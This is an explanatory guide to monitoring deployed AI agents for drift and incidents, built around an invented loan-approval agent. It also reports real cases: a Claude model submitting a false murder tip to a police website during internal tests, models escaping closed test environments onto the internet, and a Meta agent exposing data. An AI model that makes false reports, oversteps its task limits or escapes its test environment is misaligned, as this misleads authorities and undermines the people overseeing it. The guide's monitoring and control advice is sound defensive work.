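The three-sigma method works poorly for the average number of tool calls, because stuck cases don't arrive evenly. If the agent handles 400 cases a day and an average of one gets stuck, taking 300 calls instead of six, some days will have no stuck cases and others will have three. The daily mean will then move between 6 and 8.2 even if the agent hasn't changed. Limits wide enough to allow for this variation would miss a moderate rise across ordinary cases. The share of cases above or below a set number of calls is easier to monitor than the mean and more sensitive than the median. The lender can track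 the share with more than eight calls to catch retries, and the share with fewer than four to catch early stopping. If 10% of cases normally take more than eight calls, the upper limit for a day with 400 cases is 14.5%. In the income fault, about half of all cases take more than eight, which is far above the limit.

For uncommon outcomes, the lender should set the limit from exact probabilities or from past days. Suppose 1% of cases, or four a day, normally use fewer than four tool calls. The three-sigma formula puts the upper limit just below 10 cases a day. Chance alone would produce 10 or more on about 0.8% of days, roughly six times as often as the formula implies.

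### Rare, serious acts

None of these methods helps when the failure is a single act. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe a suspect.

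In an automated internal test, the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Its instructions told it never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change that view.

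The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, according to a police statement in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police, who had not known about the tip, called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact".

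No reasonable limit on a rate would have caught the tip. If the loan agent sent one false report to the police in a month of 12,000 cases, that would be less than 0.01% of cases. Reviewing a random 1% of traces would give the lender a 1% chance of finding it. Even if 1,000 random traces contained no such report, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or more than one case a day. At a large AI company, incidents can make up a far smaller share of traces. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet from tests meant to be closed.

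To catch acts like these, an operator has to check each action. If the loan agent has no reason to contact the police or pay anyone outside the lender, the normal count is zero and the first attempt can trigger an alarm. The list of such actions has to include more than what the agent's instructions prohibit. A rule that stopped every form submission on a live government website would have caught the tip, which a rule based only on what Anthropic had told the model not to do could have missed.

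Checking an action before it takes effect is better still. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the police tip, Anthropic also added automatic blocking to its web tools. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that these checks stopped all the cases the company had disclosed. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how many new kinds of harmful act the checks would stop. Broader checks also flag more harmless actions, and as with flags on single sessions, most flags will be false when real attempts are rare.

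## Finding out what changed

An alarm gives the lender a number and a date, such as an approval rate of 70% since Tuesday. To find the cause, staff can check whether the log changed, then the cases, then the system. More than one of them may have changed. The log comes first because it is often the quickest to check and because a faulty log would make the other two checks unreliable.

### Did the log change?

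A signal can move because the lender changed how it records or counts decisions. Suppose a software upgrade renames the field that holds the income result. The program that counts verified cases still looks for the old name, so the share of cases with verified income falls from 95% to zero, although the agent gets the same records as before. If only half the servers have the upgrade, the share falls to about 48%, which looks more like a failing tool.

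Hidden fields can mislead in the same way. Claude's reasoning disappeared from Claude Code users' stored logs in March 2026, but bcherny said the change only hid it from the interface. At the lender, a new privacy filter might blank out income figures before storage, and a counting program could then mistake every usable income result for an empty one.

Changes to sampling rules are harder to notice. Storing every trace is expensive, so a team might keep all traces with more than eight tool calls, which are the most useful for finding faults, and a random 10% of the rest. On a normal day, 40 of the lender's 400 cases take more than eight calls. Under the new rule, the lender stores those 40 and only 36 of the other 360. The share of long cases in the stored traces then rises from 10% to 53%, about the same as when the income tool failed. The lender can correct for this by counting each short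 trace as ten cases, which brings the total back to 400 and the share of long cases back to 10%.

The best check on the log is a record that the agent's logging software doesn't write. If the log shows 280 approvals a day but the lender sent only 248 loan offers a day, the fault is in the log or the counting program. The credit bureau's invoice shows how many reports the agent bought, and the income tool's provider may keep its own count of successful lookups.

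An analyst can also run the old and new counting programs on the same day's raw traces. If the totals differ, at least part of the shift comes from the change in counting. A shift that begins in every segment at the minute of a logging upgrade is weaker evidence that logging caused it, because the same release may have changed the agent too.

### Did the cases change?

In the original loan example, the applicants stay the same and the broken income tool causes the whole rise in approvals from 62% to 70%. In this variant, the rate rises by the same amount, but the mix of applicants changes as well:

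| Invented variant | Share of applications before | Share after | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 90% | 70% | 73% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 10% | 30% | 43% |
| All applicants | 100% | 100% | 62% | 70% |

The agent approves salaried applicants more often, so the overall rate would have risen even if it had treated each group as before. It also became more lenient towards both groups, or at least appears to have done. A rate decomposition splits the rise between the two causes, using averages of the "before" and "after" figures:

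changed decisions = sum over groups of (average share × change in approval rate)

= 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 13 = 4.5 points

changed applicants = sum over groups of (change in share × average approval rate)

= 0.10 × 71.5 − 0.10 × 36.5 = 3.5 points

Of the 32 extra approvals a day, 18 therefore come from changed decisions and 14 from changed applicants. Demographers have used this method since the 1950s to compare populations with different age mixes. The averages are a compromise between two results, since changed decisions would account for 5 points with the old mix of applicants and 4 with the new mix.

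The lender needs more than one day of data for this. With only 40 self-employed applicants a day, the group's daily approval rate has a standard error of about eight points, so a rise from 30% to 43% could easily be chance. Over a week, the standard error falls to about three points.

Unmeasured differences are a more serious problem, because the formula counts them as changed decisions. Suppose the agent has always approved 80% of salaried applicants who have been in their job for over two years and 50% of other salaried applicants. If the first group grows from 67% to 77% of salaried applicants, the approval rate for all salaried applicants rises from 70% to 73% without any change in the agent. Changed decisions would then account for only about 2 of the 8 points. The formula can also understate how far the agent has loosened its standards, for example if the new self-employed applicants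 have weaker finances than the old ones.

Adding job tenure to the groups would fix this error, but the lender can never be sure that it has measured everything relevant. It should also group cases only by facts that were fixed before the agent started work. In the original example, grouping cases by whether the agent verified the applicant's income would attribute about 3.3 of the 8 points to a changed mix of cases. The applicants were the same, but the broken tool had moved cases from one group to the other.

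### Replaying stored cases

A replay avoids the problem of unmeasured differences because it gives the same applications to both versions of the system. The lender takes a sample of applications from before the alarm and another from after it, and runs each sample through the old and new versions in a copy of the system that cannot issue loans. If the decomposition above is right, the approval rates will be close to these:

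| Invented replay | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier applications | 62% | 67% |
| Recent applications | 66% | 70% |

The new version's approval rate is 5 percentage points higher than the old version's on the earlier applications and 4 points higher on the recent ones, an average of 4.5 points. If longer job tenure explained the rise among salaried applicants, the old version would instead approve about 69% of the recent applications, and the lender would know that most of the rise came from a change in the applicants.

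The lender also has to choose between giving the agent the tool results stored in each trace and letting it call the live tools again. With stored results from before the fault, a replay would show no change after the income tool broke, because every record would still be there. With live tools, the approval rate would rise. Running both replays would therefore rule out the model and the prompt as the cause and point to a tool. However, a new version may make a call that has no stored result, and live tools may return today's income for an application from last spring.

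Sometimes the old version is no longer available. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, according to Abraham and Bucknall, although Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10. They also note that fixing a model's temperature or random seed doesn't guarantee that the provider will keep serving the same version. None of the nine providers they studied let customers verify that the model answering them was the one in the provider's published safety tests. A lender that cannot rerun the old version can still compare the new version's decisions with those in its log, but the log has only one old decision for each case.

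### Random variation between runs

A language model's decisions vary between runs, so some will change in a replay even if the system hasn't. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, measured this variation in a deployed agent that answers questions about product documentation. They asked it 739 questions ten times each, with the same model, tools and documents throughout. The agent found the right page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

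A language model then judged whether each pair of answers to the same question meant the same thing, and about 24% of the pairs (8,092 of 33,255) did not. A replay of this agent could therefore show a difference in about a quarter of cases even if nothing had changed. Gupta and colleagues also looked for the step where these pairs of runs first diverged. The most common cause was a different number of searches in the first round, so the number of tool calls varied too. Wording varied much more than meaning, so exact text is a poor basis for comparison.

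Setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop results from varying between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks, ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature. The best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the rates still varied at temperature zero. With one set of supporting software, one model solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature but only 20.4% at zero. A lender that replayed its cases at zero to get more consistent results could be testing a system that behaves differently from the live one.

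Repeated runs may also differ because some don't finish. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the entertainment and navigation systems in cars. In repeated runs with the same model, short tasks ended the same way every time, but the outcomes of long tasks varied. The agent never gave conflicting verdicts on the same task, but some runs stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. An operator that counted those errors as refusals would see a change in decisions, even though the agent had made no decision in those runs.

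To allow for all this, the lender can run the old version twice and use the differences between the two runs as a baseline. Here are invented results for 1,000 earlier applications:

| Decisions that differ | Old version, run twice | Old version against new |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, then approved | 30 | 80 |
| Approved, then declined | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 60 (6%) | 110 (11%) |

*RADE* proposes the second total as a measure of disagreement, but more than half of it is ordinary variation. The direction of the changes is more informative, because 80 decisions changed to approval and only 30 changed the other way. Random changes would split about evenly and would produce a split this uneven only a few times in a million. The 50 additional approvals match the rise from 62% to 67% in the replay.

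Running each application several times through both versions would also show which decisions had really changed. If the old version declined an application in all five runs and the new version approved it in all five, it is a better case to investigate than one with mixed results from both. Staff can read the two versions' traces for such an application side by side and look for the step where they diverge.

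### Running two versions side by side

The lender can also compare versions on live applications by doing a shadow run. The new version receives a copy of each application and its decision goes into the log, but only the old version's decision takes effect. Both versions process the same applications on the same day, with the same tools and documents. The shadow version must not be able to send letters, move money or change records. Running it roughly doubles computing costs.

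Alternatively, the lender can assign applicants at random to one version or the other. This eventually produces repayment labels for the loans that each version approves, but it exposes real people to a version that may be faulty.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies test every update to a rented model before adopting it, with automatic gates that block any update that fails set safety or performance standards. This works only if the provider makes updates optional. If the provider changes the model behind an existing name, the lender can no longer run the old version alongside the new one.

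A side-by-side run also misses any fault both versions share. If the income tool is broken, both might approve 70% of applicants, and the comparison would show no difference. The lender would need last month's stored cases, or a probe set with a baseline from last month, to see that both had become more lenient.

### Testing one change at a time

When several things have changed, the lender has to separate their effects. If it replaced both the model and the prompt, it can replay the same cases with the old model and new prompt, and again with the new model and old prompt. If either change alone produces the rise in approvals, the lender should fix that change. If neither does, the rise may come from the two changes interacting.

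Three problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline because each affected different users on a different schedule. To find out whether Claude Code's prompt had contributed, Anthropic removed lines from it and measured the effect of each. This test traced the 3% drop to an instruction to write less.

OpenAI carried out a similar search after users complained that its coding agent Codex had got worse around mid-September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. The team ran evaluations on successive versions of the program, on two months of prompt changes, on each type of hardware, and with web search enabled. It also moved all staff to the setup that customers used, and audited and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on and off, so that faults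 would be easier to find.

The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Prompt changes and web search had not contributed. The team also compared the exact text sent to the model over several months and found two extra line breaks around the tool description, which did not affect performance.

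Part of the explanation was a change in how people used Codex. More sessions had grown long enough for the program to replace earlier material with a summary, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as these summaries accumulated. Users had also connected more outside tools. A team that looked only for a software bug would have missed both trends. OpenAI found several small causes but didn't show how much each contributed. Its account is unusually full, though the company was examining its own product.

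### Probe sets

A probe set tests directly whether the system has changed, because the lender sends the same inputs every time. The lender might write 20 invented applications and send each one through the live agent five times a day, marked so that no loan is issued and the results are excluded from the daily counts. Some should be close to the decision boundary, where a small change in the system is more likely to alter the decision. The others should be clear approvals and refusals, where a changed decision would reveal a more serious fault.

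Probes can also target a particular check. Suppose an invented applicant claims to earn $4,000 a month, but a test record the lender has placed in the live income tool shows $2,000. The agent should decline the loan. If it starts to approve this applicant often, it is no longer using the record, and the trace would show whether the tool has failed or the agent has stopped consulting it.

The probe set has to run through the same tools, prompts and filters as real applications. It still covers only the situations that staff thought to include. Twenty applications from salaried people would not reveal a change in how the agent treats the self-employed. The expected answers also change when the lender changes its rules, so staff should run the old and new probe sets together for a while to keep the record continuous.

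### Changes that providers don't announce

Researchers have used very small probe sets to look for unannounced changes in rented models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Every hour, the researchers sent the one-letter prompt "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these log probabilities.

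The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over consecutive 24-hour periods. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year of observation. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers flagged no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

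These are suspected changes because the providers did not confirm them. The researchers asked four providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the reply, so it can be used on endpoints that don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned them. The method looks for short prompts, called border inputs, for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token each time, but on a border input it may alternate between two. A tiny change in the model can make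 one of them stop appearing.

The researchers found border inputs for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This doesn't show that changes became more common, because the trial was short and its endpoints and thresholds differed from those in the log-probability study.

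Leshin and colleagues' e-value system, described earlier, instead sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts and compares the meaning of the replies.

| | Log probabilities | Border inputs | Behavioural fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs from the provider | Token probabilities | Text only | Text only |
| Preparation for each endpoint | None beyond a baseline | Search for near-tied prompts | None beyond a baseline |
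| Requests per check | 1 | 15 | 800 |
| Smallest changes tested | One step of further training | One step of further training | Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 |

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with log probabilities and $2.20 with border inputs. Fingerprints need more than 50 times as many requests as border inputs, though each is only a few tokens long. But the same fingerprint prompts work for every model and remain usable after a change, whereas an operator may have to search for new border inputs.

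The two cheaper methods are also very sensitive, and could usually distinguish a model from a copy that had received a single step of further training on one example. They had more trouble with LoRA, a lighter form of training that alters a model much less. Leshin and colleagues did not test fingerprints on the same benchmark, so the figures for all three methods aren't directly comparable.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test for resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the test has the model make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, and compares the answers with a stored set from a trusted source. An audit takes 250 requests. For each of the four models whose costs the paper analysed, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and reached the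 right verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

Providers can make such monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, which rules out one-token checks there. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, so an operator should check its contract before automating these tests.

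### Detected changes that don't affect decisions

A change at an endpoint may not change any of the lender's decisions. One of the 37 suspected changes seems to have been cosmetic, since the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Another provider, Parasail, confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that a change they had detected came from switching hardware after a machine failed. The switch might have affected some answers slightly, but Parasail had not replaced the model.

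The sensitive methods detect changes far too small to matter in most cases. Suppose an update lowers the probability that the agent approves a strong applicant from 99% to 98%. With enough data, a test based on probabilities could detect this, but the lender would refuse only one more in every 100 such applicants. Border inputs also overstate the effect of a small change, because researchers choose them for being near ties and most loan applications are not.

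The tests can also miss changes that matter. Sending the letter "x" would not trigger a new filter for questions about poisons, and checking the provider's endpoint would not reveal a broken income tool or an outdated rule in the lender's own documents. The tests don't identify the cause of a change either. Miao and colleagues found that different settings could trigger their test even when the model was the same, and that the test alone could not distinguish a substituted model from a change in retrieval or tools.

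An endpoint check is most useful for deciding when to run a replay. When the check detects a change, the lender can rerun a few hundred stored applications and see whether approvals, evidence use or tool calls have changed more than they normally do between runs. If they haven't, the lender can record the endpoint change and carry on.

### Reading the signals together

Looking at several signals together narrows down the cause more than looking at any one alone. A rise in approvals has many possible causes, but if tool calls also rise and fewer cases have usable evidence, a failing tool becomes the most likely. These patterns are starting points, since two faults at once can produce almost any combination of signals. They are based on reasoning, except where the last column gives other evidence.

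| Signals that move together | Where to look first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More tool calls, less evidence, more approvals | A failing tool whose missing results the agent treats as passed checks | Partly supported: Kraishan measured extra calls after tool faults, but not approvals |
| Fewer calls, less evidence, approvals steady or higher | An agent that skips checks after a change of prompt or model | One account of a credit pilot describes skipped checks, without approval rates |
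| More refusals, fewer calls | A new filter or prompt that stops cases early | Partly supported: Weidener and colleagues found that prompts changed refusals, but did not count tool calls |
| More approvals, other signals steady | A changed cut-off or rule, or different applicants | Reasoning |
| More calls, evidence and approvals steady | Harder cases, or a model that checks its work more | Reasoning |
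| Fewer calls, less recorded evidence, approvals steady | Reuse of stored records, or a new log format | Reasoning |
| Every signal jumps at the same minute in all segments | The log or the counting program | Reasoning |

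## What operators do after an alarm

An operator can limit the harm from a fault before finding the cause. Suppose the loan agent's income tool starts to fail on a Friday morning. The falling share of cases with verified income triggers an alarm that evening, but nobody reads it until Monday.

### Confirming the alarm

Before changing anything, staff save a copy of the traces, prompts, settings and version numbers, because a repair can destroy evidence they will need. They then draw 30 of the weekend's approvals at random and look up what the income tool returned for each. About 11 of them should have no usable income result, compared with one or two in a normal sample. Staff don't need to read the whole traces, which Huo and colleagues point out can exceed 100,000 tokens for a long task, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Once the sample shows that the agent has been approving people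 without the required check, staff treat the alarm as an incident.

AWS recommends sending alarms about slow responses and errors to automated investigation, those about changes in behaviour to a person, and those about possible security breaches straight to senior staff. The person who receives a behavioural alarm needs the authority to stop the agent. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was often unclear what should happen after someone detects an anomaly, or who could act on it.

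### Limiting the harm

If the lender's own change caused the shift, such as a new prompt or cut-off, staff can roll back to the previous version. That probably wouldn't help here, because the old version would call the same broken tool. The lender can instead hold some of the agent's decisions and have staff make them. If each case takes 15 minutes, the daily workload depends on how much the lender holds:

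| Invented response | Cases held per day | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every decision | 400 | 100 |
| Hold all approvals | 280 | 70 |
| Hold approvals without a usable income result | 101 | 25 |

The narrowest hold is the least disruptive, but it works only if staff know which cases are affected and trust the log. They might hold all approvals on Monday morning and narrow the hold by the afternoon. Refusals can still go out, since this fault makes the agent too lenient. If the agent had become too strict, the lender would hold refusals instead.

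In some settings, pausing a system can itself cause harm. When the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, for example, nurses stopped getting false alarms but also lost any correct warnings.

### Automatic steps and wrong pauses

Software can safely save the evidence, draw the sample, run the probe set and call someone, because none of these steps changes a decision. It can also enforce a rule on each case, such as holding any approval without a usable income result. On a normal day, this would hold 12 approvals, or three hours of work. During the fault, it would have held every unverified approval from Friday morning onwards. The rule should run in ordinary code outside the agent, so the agent cannot skip it.

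An automatic pause on all approvals is a bigger step. Suppose a one-day pause drives a tenth of the approved applicants to other lenders. At $500 of profit on each good loan, the lender loses about $12,000, whether or not there is a fault. A day of the fault costs it about $72,000, based on the earlier figures for bad loans and wrong refusals. Leaving aside the cost of staff time, the pause pays for itself if at least one alarm in six is real and staff then decide the held cases correctly.

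It is therefore reasonable to let one or two reliable signals pause lending automatically. If all 200 of the lender's daily checks could do so, false alarms would stop lending about every other day. The calculation also leaves out the harm to applicants, who might lose a house they had agreed to buy. Someone should therefore be on call to review an automatic pause within an hour or two.

Some failures happen too fast for a daily count to catch in time. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. Preventing that kind of harm requires checks on individual actions.

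### Correcting past decisions

An alarm can come days after a small shift begins, so staff search the log for the first cluster of empty income results. In this example, the tool had failed for three full days. The agent approved 303 people without a usable income result in that time, about 96 more than it would have approved if the tool had worked.

Staff now have to verify the income of all 303 applicants and decide their cases again, because the log doesn't show which of them are the 96. The lender may be able to withdraw offers that applicants haven't yet signed. If it has already paid out a loan that the borrower can't afford, it may have to offer smaller payments over a longer period. It should tell these borrowers that it approved them without the usual check, what will happen to their loan and whom to contact.

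Wrongly refused applicants need attention sooner, since they may be borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender should reopen all affected refusals without waiting for appeals, because few people appeal.

All of this depends on how long the lender keeps its records. The false police tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 went unnoticed for 72 days. If a fault at the lender went unnoticed that long and the lender deleted each record after 30 days, it could not identify most of the people affected.

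### Adding the failure to future tests

Before restarting the agent, engineers can test it with a simulated income tool that reports success but returns no data. They should run the test several times, because the agent's behaviour varies, and pass the agent only if it never approves the applicant. Other versions of the test could return a cut-off record or another person's income. Once the agent passes, staff can check its first 50 or so live approvals before they go out.

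Many teams probably lack tests like this. Huo and colleagues observe that developers inspect traces while debugging but rarely turn those checks into automated tests. They cite research that found only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. Most of those tests concerned security, which means few would have checked how an agent handles a failing tool.

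### Legal and supervisory duties

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed some of these duties. US bank supervisors have guidance on model risk.

| Rule | Status for a lender in December 2026 | What it asks for |
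|---|---|---|
| AI Act: log-keeping | Starts December 2, 2027 | Automatic records of events, kept for at least six months |
| AI Act: monitoring after release | Applicable since August 2, 2026, but with doubtful effect | Data on performance and legal compliance |
| AI Act: serious-incident reports | Applicable since August 2, 2026, but with doubtful effect | Reports of specified harms |
| US guidance on model risk | Current since April 17, 2026, but not binding | Evidence that a model performs as expected |

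None of these rules specifically requires an operator to track approval rates, refusals, evidence use or tool calls. Logs that meet the EU requirements would often contain enough information to count these, and a company could include the counts in the monitoring plan that the Act requires. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template.

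The effect of the monitoring and reporting duties is doubtful because they and the rules that define high-risk systems start on different dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists both duties as applicable since August 2 to AI in certain regulated products. But the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as credit and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended Act also covers systems already in use by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On a literal reading, neither duty yet binds a lender whose loan agent is already running.

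Where reporting applies, the EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider to do it. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A lender that built its own agent would be the provider. It would have to report a serious incident as soon as it established that the system had probably caused it, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

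An alarm alone doesn't trigger this duty, because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The 96 extra loans might not qualify, but a silent shift that made the agent refuse more applicants from one ethnic group could, because serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The provider must also investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before doing any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule probably allows an emergency rollback, but it is another reason to save a copy of the system beforehand.

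As of July 2026, companies still had no final guidance from the European Commission on reporting serious AI incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented a draft on September 26, nearly two months after the legal deadline for the final version.

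The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It advises them to monitor whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change, and to have procedures for dealing with problems. The same advice applies to models bought from vendors, even if the bank can't see the code. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

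The revision doesn't mention how often staff override a model, a behavioural signal that the 2011 guidance it replaced told banks to analyse. It also excludes agents, but banks are still expected to decide on suitable controls for them. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the supervisors intend to ask for information on generative and agentic AI. That request had not yet been issued as of July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

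### The state of practice

Rao and colleagues combined their workshops with a review of 87 papers and concluded that best practices, tested methods and even common terms for monitoring are at an early stage. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and said people lacked incentives to report them.

Srikumar and Nguyen similarly argue that mature systems for monitoring agents at scale don't yet exist, and that engineering budgets determine what companies monitor more than risk does. Both works show what practitioners find difficult, but neither measured how many organisations monitor their AI systems.

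### Storage and privacy

Srikumar and Nguyen warn that a bank would find it impractical to keep and process a record of every step its agents take. For a small lender, storage is cheap. A 100,000-token trace takes up roughly 400 kilobytes, so 400 traces a day would fill less than 60 gigabytes in a year. Having a second model read them all would cost more, because it would process 40 million tokens a day.

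One remedy is to run a check that uses little compute on every case, and a more compute-intensive one only on the cases the first flags. Anthropic used this approach to cut the extra compute needed for its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. Those classifiers look for policy violations in a model's output, so the reduction could be different for traces.

Srikumar and Nguyen also suggest sampling, as network engineers do when they log one packet in every 1,000. A sample can reveal a fault, but it can't identify all 303 borrowers whose cases the lender has to reopen. The lender therefore needs at least a short record of every decision, with the application number, the system version, the outcome and whether each check returned a usable result. It can keep full traces for a random sample and for cases that triggered a check.

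The short record also helps with privacy, because "income verified: yes" reveals much less than a payslip. But applicants still aren't anonymous. According to a paper cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify a user even without a name. The lender can store names separately from the decision records, limit who can link the two, and delete full traces sooner than the short records. Once the traces are deleted, though, the lender can no longer find faults that show up only in their details.

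### Alert load and split records

Security teams already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen expect the same problem with agents. Reviewers also need the expertise to judge whether an agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory. Two reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each file can check 64 a day. If alarms regularly flag 150 a day, the files will pile up or the reviewers will start approving them by habit.

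The lender can start with the alarms that involve the most people or harm that is hard to undo. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly recommend monitoring an agent that runs compliance checks on loans more closely than one that summarises meetings. If there are still too many files to review, the lender can hire more reviewers or let the agent decide fewer cases.

Records are also often split between companies. The lender knows whom it approved, the model's provider knows when it changed the model, and the income tool's owner may know when the tool failed. Commercial secrecy and privacy promises to business customers can prevent them from sharing this information, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite.

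The lender can partly solve this by recording every request it sends to an outside service and every reply it receives. Those records would have shown the empty income results without help from the tool's owner. The lender still needs a contract that requires suppliers to announce changes and report faults. Preferably, the contract would also require a shared reference number for each request so both sides can find the same case.

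### Steering a rate back to its target

Staff under pressure to clear an alarm may bring the monitored number back to normal without fixing the system's decisions. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this risk, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to control it.

Suppose a manager sees the approval rate at 70% and tightens the limit on debt payments as a share of verified income until the rate returns to 62%. The new limit affects only applicants whose income the agent has verified:

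| Approvals per day, invented example | Normal | Tool broken | Rate steered back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income verified | 236 of 380 | 179 of 288 | 147 of 288 |
| Income not verified | 12 of 20 | 101 of 112 | 101 of 112 |
| All applicants | 248 (62%) | 280 (70%) | 248 (62%) |

The approval-rate alarm stops, but the agent still makes about 32 extra loans a day without an income check. It now also refuses 32 people a day who would have qualified under the old limit. Staff could clear the alarm just as easily by widening the alarm's limits or adopting 70% as the new baseline.

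Some lenders have a good reason to steer their approval rate, such as having a fixed amount to lend each month. They can then learn little about faults from that rate, and have to rely more on evidence use and default rates.

The lender can make steering harder by treating an unusual approval rate as a reason to investigate and by not rewarding managers for keeping it at 62%. While an alarm is open, someone outside the lending team should approve any change to a cut-off, alarm limit or baseline. Staff should close the alarm only when they have found the cause and a new random sample of traces shows that the agent is checking income again.
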